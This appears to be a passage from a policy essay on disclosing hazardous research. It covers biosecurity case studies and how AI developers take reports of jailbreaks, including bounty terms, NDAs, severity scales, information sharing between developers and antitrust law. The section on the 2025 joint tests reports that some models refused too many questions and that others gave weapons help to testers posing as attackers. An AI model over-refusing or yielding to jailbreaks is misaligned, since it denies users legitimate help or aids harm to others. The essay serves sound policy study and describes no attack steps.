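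Noyce and Evans replied to their critics that talented scientists could already work from earlier papers, that the work still required rare skills, and that the same techniques might lead to cancer treatments. Thiel (2018), in *Synthetic viruses*, agreed that the paper made little difference to the risk of someone recreating smallpox, though he had handled it as an editor for *PLOS ONE*. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist on the WHO committee, thought the paper contained new and useful techniques, but would not name them to NPR for fear of drawing attention to them. Critics of a hazardous paper are therefore at a disadvantage, because they cannot prove their point in public without adding to the hazard.

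Evans had told the WHO committee he wanted to show that recreating a poxvirus was a real possibility. He had already achieved that aim with the most relevant officials, whom he warned 14 months before publication. The paper offered something to other poxvirus researchers, but it also made its full methods available to everyone else.

### Scientists who argued against their own project

Mirror bacteria are hypothetical synthetic organisms built from mirror images of the molecules that ordinary life uses. Immune systems might fail to recognise them. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that laboratories could build mirror bacteria within 10 to 30 years and should not do so. Two of them wrote in Think Global Health that some of the 38 had spent years working towards the technology.

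The synthetic biologist Kate Adamala spent much of 2023 and 2024 in private discussions with specialists in other fields, who told her things about the immune system that she had not known. She and her colleagues then abandoned their work on mirror cells, as Zimmer (2024) reported in The New York Times. They gave up the chance to be first to build one, but gained authorship of a prominent paper arguing that nobody should. Their warning was more credible because they had a professional interest in the opposite conclusion. The group that wrote the paper included two Nobel laureates and 16 members of national academies. Established scientists could probably give up such work for a paper more easily than a student whose whole thesis was on mirror cells.

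The 38 scientists went public early with their warning about mirror life so that people could discuss restrictions while the technical barriers were still high. Unlike a working jailbreak, the warning was of little use to an attacker in 2024. But a hostile government may have learned from it what to work towards, and the scientists could promise restraint only for themselves. Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, found wide agreement that nobody should create mirror life, but reported that preventing it was proving difficult. Glickstein (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, reported that policy discussions were still at an early stage in November 2026.

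### A gap in DNA screening

Companies that make DNA to order check customers' requests to keep people from buying the genes for a toxin or a dangerous virus. Microsoft researchers found in late 2023 that AI tools for designing proteins could produce altered versions of toxins that these checks often missed. They made the discovery while working on an example for a biosecurity workshop and tested it only on computers, so it is unclear how many of the altered proteins would have been toxic.

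The researchers copied the way software companies handle an unpatched flaw. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* says they told a small group at the workshop, then worked confidentially for ten months with DNA companies, biosecurity organisations and policymakers. Horvitz says in *The Paraphrase Project* that four DNA companies helped test the screening software and develop patches. Screening companies around the world then adopted the patches. The team released a preprint in December 2024 and published a paper in *Science* on 2 October 2025.

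Even after the patches, publishing the team's data and software might still help someone evade screening. The researchers consulted government agencies and biosecurity experts. Some wanted full openness so that other scientists could check and extend the work, while others wanted restraint.

The team published the paper without the sensitive material, which it gave to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation. IBBIS sorts the material into tiers by how dangerous it is. Applicants must give their identity, affiliation and intended use, and a committee of biosecurity experts decides whether to approve them. Approved applicants sign an agreement with non-disclosure terms before they receive anything. IBBIS can release material publicly once the danger has passed, and another trusted organisation would take over if IBBIS closed. Microsoft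 provided an endowment to fund this arrangement indefinitely.

*Science* accepted the arrangement. Microsoft believes this was the first time a leading journal had formally endorsed tiered access for an information hazard. The paper's 12 authors, some of them from outside Microsoft, got the usual credit because everyone can read and cite their main results. The authors may have lost a few citations if papers with open data attract more.

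The Microsoft team had several advantages over the bird flu teams. The people who needed the warning first were a small, identifiable group of companies that could fix the problem by updating software, whereas no comparable fix existed for a new influenza virus. Microsoft also designed the restrictions itself, while the bird flu teams had to rely on a government to build a system after they had submitted their papers. Microsoft could also pay to store the withheld material, which a university group or a lone jailbreaker could not do.

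### How the four cases compare

| | Who decided | How long details stayed private | Who got credit | What came out early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird flu | Researchers and journals, with government advice and Dutch export controls | 7 to 8 months after the NSABB's first review | Both teams | The general result, in an official statement |
| Horsepox | Researchers, their funder and one journal | About 18 months | The researchers and Tonix | News of the synthesis, six months before the paper |
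| Mirror bacteria | The scientists who wrote the warning | One to two years of private talks | All 38 authors | No known leak |
| DNA screening | Researchers, after consultation, with the journal's agreement | About a year until the preprint, with some material still restricted | 12 authors | No known leak |

Every group got authorship of a published paper, including the horsepox team, which published its methods in full, and the screening team, which withheld some of its methods. Journals therefore neither penalised nor rewarded restraint, which took up the screening team's time and cost Microsoft money. A finder without that time or money would need someone else to provide it.

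### Objections to vetted access

Vetted access may favour researchers at rich institutions. A committee can check a well-known university more easily than a small laboratory or an independent researcher, just as GISAID is slower to approve people who apply with a Gmail address. In January 2026, NTI, an American non-profit, published a framework for controlling access to biological AI tools that is meant to balance security with equitable access. But people in other countries might not trust even a fair committee. In the National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017), the biosecurity specialist Piers Millett reported that many developing countries suspect the United States of raising such concerns to protect its technological lead.

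Restrictions also make it harder for other scientists to find mistakes. *Nature* decided in 2012 that it would not redact key findings or send them only to selected readers. Its editor, Philip Campbell, later told the National Academies that redaction hinders peer review and follow-up research, and that uncertainty about getting credit might discourage young scientists from entering the field. IBBIS's system partly addresses these concerns because approved scientists can still repeat the work, but one who found an error might be unable to explain it publicly without breaking the non-disclosure terms. Microsoft also endowed the programme that decides who may check its research. A funder with no stake in the results would be a better choice, although Microsoft's funding does not mean that IBBIS would turn critics away.

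There are also too few cases to show which approach works best. The NSABB reviewed only six manuscripts between 2004 and 2017. *Nature* sought technical assessments of six papers in 2015 and 2016 and rejected none on grounds of risk. These figures include only work that reached a journal or the board, so they leave out scientists who abandoned a dangerous experiment or never wrote up the result, and kept quiet about it. Adamala's decision to stop is public only because her group wanted other laboratories to stop too.

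## Reviews of how AI developers take reports from outside researchers

Microsoft could set its own restrictions on the protein-design material it withheld, but an outsider who finds a jailbreak usually has to accept whatever terms the developer offers, if any. In August 2024, no technology company had a formal process for paying independent researchers who found safety flaws in its chatbot's answers, according to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024). Anthropic was just starting to test one.

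Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, analysed the reporting policies of 264 companies that build AI products, from makers of leading models to data science platforms. Of these, 40% ran a bug bounty, 16% ran an unpaid vulnerability disclosure programme, 8% gave only a contact address and 36% had no public channel. Only 48 companies mentioned flaws specific to AI, and they accepted reports of some kinds much more readily than others.

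| Type of flaw | Times accepted | Times excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 |
| Actions without proper authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Copying a model's design or weights | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection (planting instructions that a model then follows) | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (made-up answers) | 1 | 6 |

Companies were most willing to accept reports of flaws that threatened their customers' data or their own intellectual property. Yet most public AI incidents concern unsafe content, according to Piao and colleagues. The figures for jailbreaks come from only 11 mentions because most companies had no stated position on jailbreaks. If a company's policy doesn't mention jailbreaks, a researcher who finds one can't tell whether the company would thank her, ignore her or close her account.

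### Twelve reporting systems and one form

Longpre and colleagues' FLARE-AI study compared 12 reporting systems. Four belonged to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the rest to security coordinators, incident databases and similar bodies. Only three of the systems let finders stay anonymous. Nine allowed public disclosure, and eight had some process for coordinating with other organisations. The team also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025.

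These counts overstate how useful the systems are for reporting jailbreaks. Anthropic's vulnerability disclosure programme met all three criteria, but it excluded problems with the content of a model's answers and told people to email jailbreaks to a separate address. In May 2026, Anthropic closed that programme to new reports and replaced it with a paid bug bounty, which also excludes jailbreaks (Anthropic, 2026). Companies may also have a process for coordination without using it. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw.

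Many of the AI researchers interviewed did not know about the existing channels for reporting flaws. Reporting forms ranged from seven fields for OpenAI's bug bounty to 53 for MITRE ATLAS, which collects reports of attacks on AI systems. Finders wanted short forms, while the people who receive reports wanted enough detail to reproduce the flaw. Recipients also wanted to know whether a finder had already published the flaw or was about to, because that affects how urgently they need to act, but only the forms from CERT/CC and Google included this question.

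The team built a reporting tool, also called FLARE-AI, so that a finder can write one report for all recipients. A researcher whose jailbreak works on four companies' models, for example, first answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does, the tool stops and directs her to the proper authorities, because even holding the evidence may be illegal. Otherwise it shows only the questions relevant to her kind of flaw. She must fill in six fields and can fill in up to 30.

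The tool then turns her answers into a file that other organisations' software can read, and suggests recipients based on the models she named. She can download the file and send it herself, or choose recipients from dozens of developers, government agencies, databases and coordinators. The tool sends each one she chooses a copy by email or through a direct connection to its reporting system.

This saves her from filling in four forms, but each company still handles the report under its own terms. The tool can't make a company reply, agree to an embargo or give her credit. By default it doesn't keep a copy of the report, so if two finders disagreed about who was first, they would have to rely on their own records or the recipients'. She must also choose recipients carefully, since a public incident database is unsuitable for a working jailbreak. One possible recipient, CERT/CC, could manage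 an embargo among the four companies.

Nobody has yet shown that FLARE-AI increases reporting. Security researchers tried early versions by filing reports on real flaws they had found, which helped the team fix confusing questions. Longpre and colleagues leave to future work whether the tool leads people to report more flaws or companies to fix them faster.

### What developers have done since 2025

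FLARE-AI grew out of an earlier appeal to developers. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, by Longpre and Appel, summarises a 2025 paper whose 34 authors wanted a standard flaw report, legal protection for good-faith researchers, bounties that cover more than security flaws, and a centre to pass reports to everyone affected. They argued that without these, many researchers report nothing or tell only one developer.

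Legal protection was weak at the time. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, argued that companies discouraged safety research by implicitly threatening to ban people who exposed flaws. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) reported that no major developer offered comprehensive protection for outside testers. According to CyberScoop, the US Department of Justice announced in 2022 that it would stop bringing criminal charges for good-faith security research under the main federal anti-hacking law. That policy covered only criminal charges, so companies could still close researchers' accounts.

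In January, HackerOne (2026) published a standard safe harbour for people who test AI systems in good faith. It protects researchers only when they test the systems of a company that has adopted it. Anthropic has its own version for its public bug bounty. In the May 2026 terms, Anthropic promises not to take legal action against people who follow its rules in good faith, but reserves the right to decide who has done so. The promise doesn't mention account bans, the penalty that worried Klyman and colleagues. It is also unclear whether the promise protects someone who reports a jailbreak, because jailbreaks are outside the programme's scope.

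Anthropic and OpenAI have done more about bounties. Both run continuing programmes that pay for universal jailbreaks in biology and have raised their rewards. Anthropic has also opened a channel for cyber jailbreaks. These changes followed the 2025 appeal, but the appeal may not have caused them, because Anthropic was already testing a jailbreak bounty in 2024 and opened the cyber channel after a dispute with the US government.

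### Checking the critics' claims

Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain mainly that most developers exclude jailbreaks from their programmes, that those paying for jailbreaks impose overly broad NDAs, and that companies grade the severity of findings by rules outsiders can't see. Both have a stake in a system that pays finders more reliably and lets them publish. Barton-Cooper has found serious universal jailbreaks, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers, including OpenAI, and for governments. But outsiders can check most of their claims about programme terms.

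| Channel | Who can report a jailbreak | Top reward | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's biology bounty | Invited testers and accepted applicants | $50,000 | NDA on all findings (April 2026 terms) |
| Anthropic's biology bounty | Accepted applicants | $35,000 | NDA, even after a fix |
| Anthropic's open biology form | Anyone | None stated | None stated |
| Anthropic's cyber channel for Fable 5 | Anyone | None | No NDA, but finder and company coordinate the timing of publication |
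| Google | Users, through feedback buttons and a legal form | None | None stated |
| Meta | Nobody, under its disclosure programme | None | Not applicable |
| SpaceXAI | Anyone, by email | None stated | None stated |

The complaint about exclusions is largely accurate. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Google, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability programmes. Longpre and colleagues also found that Google sends reports of content violations to separate channels. SpaceXAI directs people to the safety address from which Barton-Cooper received only an automatic reply.

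Barton-Cooper and Gleave overstate the problem, though, when they write that a researcher outside the bounty programmes has nowhere safe to send a jailbreak involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* offered an open form for universal biology jailbreaks in January 2026, and the company's May bug bounty terms invited people to email jailbreaks of any kind. The form promises neither payment nor a reply, so it may still be a poor option. In Barton-Cooper and Gleave's experience, getting a finding to the right team has required knowing somebody there.

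Their account of the NDAs is right. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, which opened in April 2026, put all prompts, answers, findings and communications under an NDA. In July OpenAI (2026) turned it into a continuing private programme and doubled the $25,000 reward. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* lets participants say publicly that they take part, but bars them from revealing any jailbreak without the company's consent, "even resolved ones".

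Anthropic keeps much broader rights for itself. It can use, share and publish whatever participants submit, indefinitely and without owing them anything further. It could describe a jailbreak in a research paper while the finder was still forbidden to mention it, and the terms don't require it to name the finder. Anthropic offers better terms to people who report ordinary software flaws. It offers to name them in any public disclosure, supports their right to publish once both sides have agreed on timing, and lets them report similar flaws to other companies.

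The third complaint, about hidden grading rules, fits Anthropic better than OpenAI. Anthropic pays on a sliding scale according to an internal rubric and its "sole criteria and discretion". OpenAI's April terms were clearer. Testers had to get answers to all five of its biology questions with a single prompt and without triggering moderation. But only the first person to succeed was sure of the full $25,000, and OpenAI decided what partial success was worth. If ten equally able testers had entered and the full prize was certain to be won, each could have expected $2,500 on average, while all ten would have been bound by the NDA.

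### A channel without an NDA

Anthropic's newest channel, which takes reports of cyber jailbreaks in Claude Fable 5, has much looser terms. The company launched it in the summer of 2026, when it restored access to the model after the government-ordered suspension. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, anyone can submit a report without signing an NDA, publish it after coordinating the timing with Anthropic, and tell other affected companies. Anthropic does not pay for reports submitted this way. It also said it was setting up a team to monitor its main jailbreak channels around the clock.

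Barton-Cooper and Gleave think public pressure explains why Anthropic is more open about cyber jailbreaks than biological ones. The company had just lost access to its own market over a cyber jailbreak and needed to show that it could handle the next one. But the hazards also differ. Somebody can usually repair a software flaw that a jailbroken model finds, but instructions for making a biological weapon stay dangerous after the company blocks the jailbreak. This justifies keeping the model's answers about biological weapons secret for much longer, but not stopping a finder from warning another developer that its model has the same weakness.

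Anthropic is drafting its severity scale for cyber jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. In the version Anthropic published, an assessor scores how much the jailbreak helps an attacker, how broadly it helps, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to obtain. The combined score gives a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new is CJS-0, whatever its other scores.

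Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw in December 2021, when no other tool could, would have been serious. The same jailbreak would be CJS-0 today because every scanner detects Log4Shell. Assessors can raise the calculated level if they think it understates the risk, for instance because no fix is likely soon, but they can't lower it. That partly answers the worry that companies will play down findings, although a company that assesses its own jailbreaks can still understate their severity in each of the four scores.

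The score for how easily attackers can obtain a technique could encourage finders to leak jailbreaks. A jailbreak that is already public gets the full score, while one that a trusted finder keeps confidential gets zero. This makes sense as a measure of immediate danger, but if companies based rewards or public recognition on the level, a finder who kept quiet would get a lower rating than one who leaked the same jailbreak. Companies could avoid this by basing rewards on the other three scores.

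### Are strict NDAs worth it?

The best reason for an NDA is that a jailbreak is dangerous until the developer fixes it, and sometimes afterwards. The prompts and answers from a successful biology test may contain hazardous information. Participants in Anthropic's bounty also receive its test questions and may learn how its safeguards work, which could help others defeat them. An NDA gives the company some way to act against a participant who leaks any of this.

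None of these reasons requires permanent silence about everything. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would let NDAs cover harmful answers and full prompts, but allow finders to describe their work in general terms after the problem is fixed or an agreed period has passed. Finders could also notify governments and other affected developers, which the current NDAs don't clearly allow.

A strict NDA also takes away most forms of credit. A participant can earn money, but she can't publish a paper, prove her skill to an employer or publicly establish that she was first. Some people therefore don't take part. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote a commenter on Hacker News, an online forum, who was interested in OpenAI's biology bounty but thought an NDA in that field was "a lot to ask". Others post their jailbreaks on social media. An NDA that prevents participants from leaking may therefore increase leaks by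 people who don't sign.

Nobody has measured which effect is larger. The critics rely on their own experience and a few online comments, and the companies have not published how many applicants refuse to sign. Anthropic's cyber channel could provide some evidence. If it attracts good reports and few finders publish early, permanent NDAs will be harder to defend in other areas, at least for information that is harmless once a jailbreak is fixed. The comparison will be imperfect because the cyber channel also covers a different subject from the biology bounties and does not pay.

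### Google's reasons for excluding jailbreaks

Google has given several reasons for excluding jailbreaks from its bug bounty. According to Piao and colleagues, it argued in its policy that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that fully preventing jailbreaks may be impossible. Google has also said that fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", as Barton-Cooper and Gleave report, and it prefers to collect complaints through its products. Meta also excluded some AI flaws because testers could not reproduce them consistently, and OpenAI excluded some because it could not fix them directly.

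The argument that only the user's own session is affected makes sense in ordinary security, where a flaw that lets people attack only themselves rarely earns a bounty. It also applies when a user tricks a chatbot into swearing at them. It fails when the user wants help with a weapon, because the weapon would put other people at risk.

Google has a stronger case that a complete fix is difficult. Anthropic agrees that making any model fully resistant to jailbreaks is probably impossible. But a company can block a particular jailbreak without solving the whole problem, as Anthropic did with the Amazon researchers' technique in less than three weeks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that some methods can use a few examples to block a whole class of jailbreaks.

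A better argument for Google's position is the work of sorting reports. Jailbreaks range from trivial to catastrophic, and an open, paid programme could attract the kind of worthless submissions that overwhelmed curl. Google could limit the problem as OpenAI and Anthropic do, by choosing who can take part and paying mainly for universal jailbreaks.

Google's existing feedback tools are poorly suited to reporting jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried them and found that a user can mark an answer as unsafe or report it as illegal, but cannot explain the method that produced it. Someone with a universal jailbreak could therefore show Google a bad answer but not the weakness behind it. Marking an answer as unsafe brings no acknowledgement, and reporting it as illegal comes with a warning that Google may take no action.

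### When a company would rather not know

A record that a company received a report can count against it in a negligence case, so liability may give companies another reason to avoid hearing about jailbreaks.

Accepting a report can cost a company money even when it makes the public safer, as an invented example shows. Suppose a jailbreak has a 2% chance of leading to a successful lawsuit, which would cost the company $100 million if it had never heard of the flaw. Its expected loss is $2 million. If it accepts a report and partly fixes the flaw, the chance falls to 1%, but the written record raises the cost of losing to $300 million. Its expected loss is now $3 million, plus the cost of the repair.

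Leaving aside repair costs, if a fix would halve the risk, a company can expect to pay less by not learning of the flaw if a record that it knew would more than double the damages. If the fix would remove 90% of the risk, the record would have to multiply the damages at least tenfold. Liability therefore discourages companies most from hearing about flaws they can't fix well, which is how companies describe many jailbreaks.

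The same reasoning gives a company less incentive to ignore a report it has already received. The finder probably has a copy, an automatic reply confirms delivery, and a company that did nothing would look worse in court than one that tried to fix the flaw. A company can more safely avoid knowing about jailbreaks by having no channel for reporting them, or one with no room to describe them.

There is little evidence that companies behave this way. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that in April 2026 OpenAI testified in favour of SB 3444, a bill to limit developers' liability for mass harm, and later retreated from that position after public criticism. Anthropic opposed the bill from the start. OpenAI's testimony shows that it cared about liability, but it also pays outsiders to report universal jailbreaks, which creates the kind of record that a company worried about liability would want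 to avoid. SpaceXAI did not reply to Barton-Cooper, but that could equally have been because its safety team was small or because nobody read the inbox.

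## What developers have told one another

A company may be glad to hear about a jailbreak from a rival that has already fixed it, even if it would rather not hear about it from an outsider. In March 2025 all six members of the Frontier Model Forum (Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) signed a voluntary agreement to exchange this kind of information.

### The Forum's agreement

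The agreement covers three kinds of information. Vulnerabilities are flaws in a model or its safeguards, including jailbreaks. Threats are attempts to break into or manipulate models, and members can share details of who is responsible and how they operate. Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks, or acting autonomously.

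Before its members agreed to share information more broadly, the Frontier Model Forum had helped notify researchers at other member companies about jailbreaks that Anthropic published and about OpenAI's reports on misuse, according to its *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. Both companies published these findings under their own names, so they lost no credit when rivals were told. The agreement also lets members exchange findings that nobody plans to publish, which bring no public credit.

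Members of the Frontier Model Forum may use the information they receive for nine purposes, all related to safety or security, including strengthening safeguards, designing safety tests and training a model to correct known safety gaps. The list does not include making a company's models more capable. The Forum also set up legal and technical arrangements to protect members' trade secrets and comply with antitrust law.

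Limits on use work better for jailbreaks than for news of a rival's capabilities. A company can keep a rival's jailbreaks on its safety team's computers and check who opens them. But if its managers learn that a rival's unreleased model can carry out a cyberattack unaided, they can't forget this when they next decide how fast to move. In Ding's model, that news is enough to cause pursuit.

The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, reports that members had shared information of the kinds the agreement covers, including "jailbreak repositories". They had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test datasets for handling biology and cybersecurity questions that could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. In May the Forum added that the exchange had led to concrete safety improvements. Neither statement gives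 the number of findings shared, members' response times, or any rule on whether recipients learn who found a flaw. The Future of Life Institute (2025) had already called the details of the agreement's implementation and use unclear.

It is also unclear how much members have shared about dangerous capabilities. The February update implies that they shared all three kinds of information, but its examples are security vulnerabilities, jailbreaks and safety protocols. Companies may prefer to share findings that reveal little about their progress. Or they may have shared more sensitive findings that the Forum has good reason not to publicize.

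Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass outsiders' reports on to competitors. This doesn't contradict the Forum's account, because its exchange is confidential and may consist mostly of what members' own staff find. SpaceXAI is not a member, and neither is any start-up, so a report of a jailbreak that works on models from Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXAI would reach only three of those companies through the exchange. In February the Forum said it planned to try sharing with other leading developers.

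### Three tiers for biology results

The Frontier Model Forum has also proposed rules for who should see the results of biological capability evaluations. Its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, also from March 2025, sorts the information into three tiers.

| Tier | Who sees it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | The research question, general methods, participants' expertise, models tested, safe sample tasks, main findings and limitations |
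| Trusted networks | Selected researchers, government agencies, other developers and key suppliers | Detailed accounts of how an attack could happen, full methods, detailed interpretation of results, and techniques used to draw out a capability |
| Private | The developer and others responsible for safeguards, sometimes including government | Specific flaws in a model, training data and private test datasets |

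These are general recommendations, and the tier can change depending on the result. For example, the main findings would normally be public, but not if they confirmed a specific new biological threat. Many of the experts wanted to publish techniques for drawing out a capability, but too few agreed to put them in the public tier.

Details of a specific flaw can leave the private tier once the developer fixes it, or after a set time such as 12 months. Until then, the trusted networks can learn that some model is exploitable, but not which model or how. A rival developer couldn't use that warning to check its own model. But the Forum's agreement lets members exchange jailbreaks, so the tiers are probably a default for evaluation reports, not a ban on warning a rival.

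Evaluators can still earn credit under this system because the public tier contains enough for a paper. But the tiers are designed mainly to prevent misuse and do less to discourage competitors from pursuing the same capability. A public report would normally state the level of risk, such as medium, high or critical, which may be what a competitor wants to know.

### What antitrust law allows

Antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrict competition. Some agreements, such as price-fixing, are illegal whatever the reason for them. Courts judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing how much they harm competition against how much they help it. Telling a rival about a jailbreak leaves both companies free to compete, so it is probably legal. Agreeing with the rival to delay new models until both companies' models are safe is riskier, because it could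 look like a deal to restrict supply.

Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* argues that legal uncertainty deters companies from sharing information even when doing so is probably legal. A researcher who finds a flaw in several companies' models may need to warn them within days, but company lawyers need time to review the request, and a formal government opinion often takes months. The article's writers belong to the Law Reform Institute, which advised the sponsors of a bill on the subject.

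There is little official guidance on how antitrust law applies to sharing findings about dangerous capabilities. In late 2024 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their 2000 general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. The Justice Department said the two agencies still stood by a 2014 statement that supports sharing information about cyber threats. A 2015 law exempted such sharing from antitrust law, but it was designed for conventional cybersecurity, not for evidence that a model can help make a biological weapon. In February 2026 the agencies asked for comments on possible new guidelines, according to ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026).

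The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), which the Law Reform Institute supports, would extend the approach taken in 2015 to cover AI. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced it in July. It would let companies exchange information about serious AI risks, such as help with weapons or loss of human control. A company that received information would be protected only if it used the information for security and had internal controls to limit other uses. Companies that were sued would have to prove they had acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of security.

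Under the bill's definition of that phrase, only an insubstantial part of an action may have any other purpose. If a company shared a finding and then sought credit by promoting itself as a responsible developer, an opponent might argue that publicity was a substantial part of its purpose. Sharing confidentially and leaving announcements to a neutral body would reduce that risk.

The bill would also allow companies to agree to delay or limit AI development for security reasons if they notified the Justice Department first. This is much more controversial than sharing findings. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive called for antitrust permission to coordinate a slowdown. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, giving his personal opinion, replied that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that want exemptions while lobbying for regulation (Godoy, *FTC chair suspicious of calls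 for AI antitrust exemptions*, 2026). Within a week, a private lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of illegally agreeing to slow down (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026).

The lawsuit is about the alleged slowdown, not sharing findings, but it may still make company lawyers more cautious. It also shows that official guidance, which explains the agencies' views, does not stop private plaintiffs from suing.

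Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) opposed an exemption but thought guidance would be useful. The Chamber had asked them about coordinated slowdowns, and they might object less to an exemption that covered only warnings. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Evan Miller argues that existing law already leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. The Forum's members exchanged jailbreaks without a new law, which supports his argument. But they first spent about a year working out the scope and legal protections with their lawyers, and smaller companies may not be able to afford that.

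### The joint tests of 2025

OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models in the summer of 2025, and both published their results in August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Each company relaxed some of its models' external safeguards to keep them from interfering with the tests.

OpenAI (2025) found that the Claude models matched or slightly beat its own best models at refusing to reveal secret instructions. The Claude models were easier to jailbreak than o3 and o4-mini, although errors by the automated grader explained some of the difference. On questions that tested whether models would make things up, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time, while o3 and o4-mini refused less often but gave more false answers.

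The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* reports that Anthropic found OpenAI's o3 better aligned than its own models. But GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 put up little resistance when testers posed as people planning terrorist attacks or designing biological weapons.

These results are a poor guide to which company's models were safer. For one test, OpenAI reused prompts that people had written to trick its own models. The Claude models did well on it, but they may have had weaknesses that those prompts could not reveal. Anthropic acknowledged that its setup might have put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage in tasks with external tools.

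OpenAI said outsiders had confirmed that its reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, were relatively robust. It also valued tests in areas it had not focused on, such as whistleblowing. Anthropic learned that its models refused too many questions and were weak against some jailbreaks. Each company also got to publish a critique of a competitor under its own name while looking open to criticism itself.

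Neither company gave up much in return. The models were already public, so the tests revealed little about what either company would release next. OpenAI was also already replacing the models with the most embarrassing results. It had launched GPT-5 before the results came out, and its report repeatedly mentions GPT-5's improvements in areas where Anthropic had found weaknesses.

OpenAI and Anthropic published their evaluations of each other's models despite a commercial dispute. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* reported that Anthropic had barred OpenAI from its tools earlier that month for allegedly breaking its terms by using Claude while building new models. Both companies called the exercise a pilot, and OpenAI wrote that more standardised tools would make future rounds easier. A permanent arrangement covering unreleased models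 would be a much harder test of their willingness to share.

### Did Mythos Preview speed up OpenAI?

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with much stronger cyber capabilities than earlier ones. The company gave access only to trusted partners, who used the model to improve their defences. Anthropic also finds and reports software weaknesses through Project Glasswing.

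This arrangement gave defenders a head start, but competitors also learned from the announcement that Anthropic had such a model. OpenAI soon expanded its own restricted-access programme for cybersecurity. At the US government's request, it also released GPT-5.6 first to a "small group of trusted partners".

As Ding noted, public records can't show whether Anthropic's warning changed OpenAI's release schedule. Leading developers release models so often that one company's announcement will regularly follow another's by chance. These developers also respond to the same customers, attackers and government officials.

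An invented example shows how weak the evidence is. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that the warning would speed up OpenAI's research. If it did, OpenAI would certainly expand its access programme within weeks. If it did not, there would still be a 70% chance of an expansion, since the company had other reasons for one. Seeing the expansion should raise the estimate only from 30% to 38%.

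Dated records of OpenAI's training and release plans from before and after the announcement would be much better evidence. Even if they showed that OpenAI had sped up, the cause might have been Anthropic's benchmark results rather than the warning.

### A common interest in stopping copies

Developers have a clearer commercial reason to help one another against model copying. In distillation, a developer trains one model on another's answers, as Toner (2026) explained in testimony to the US Senate. Many developers do this with their own models, but American companies say Chinese competitors have been distilling American models without permission. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported on 6 April that the three companies had begun sharing information through the Forum to detect such attempts.

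If Anthropic closes a copier's accounts, the copier can try OpenAI or Google instead. Suppose three companies have equally useful models and each has an independent 80% chance of stopping a copier. All three would stop the copier only 51% of the time. If one company improved its own chance to 100%, that figure would rise to 64%. If sharing information raised every company's chance to 95%, it would rise to 86%. Each company therefore has a selfish reason to improve its rivals' defences.

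Developers have a weaker common interest in sharing jailbreaks than in sharing information about copying. If a rival fails to fix a jailbreak, the rival's reputation suffers first, and some of its customers may switch to a competitor. Information about copying is also less revealing, because companies can exchange details of suspicious accounts, network addresses and patterns of use without disclosing a weakness in their own safeguards or a new capability.

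Fighting copying may also make the public safer, because a copied model may lack the original's safeguards, and whoever made the copy may let anyone download it. Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, told Congress that copying had helped shrink the American lead over foreign models from 12–18 months to 4–6 months. He represents companies that want help against copying. The UK's AI Security Institute also found that the gap in cyber capabilities between downloadable models and those that companies keep on their own servers narrowed from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 months in mid-2026. That supports his claim that others are catching up, but it doesn't show how much copying contributed.

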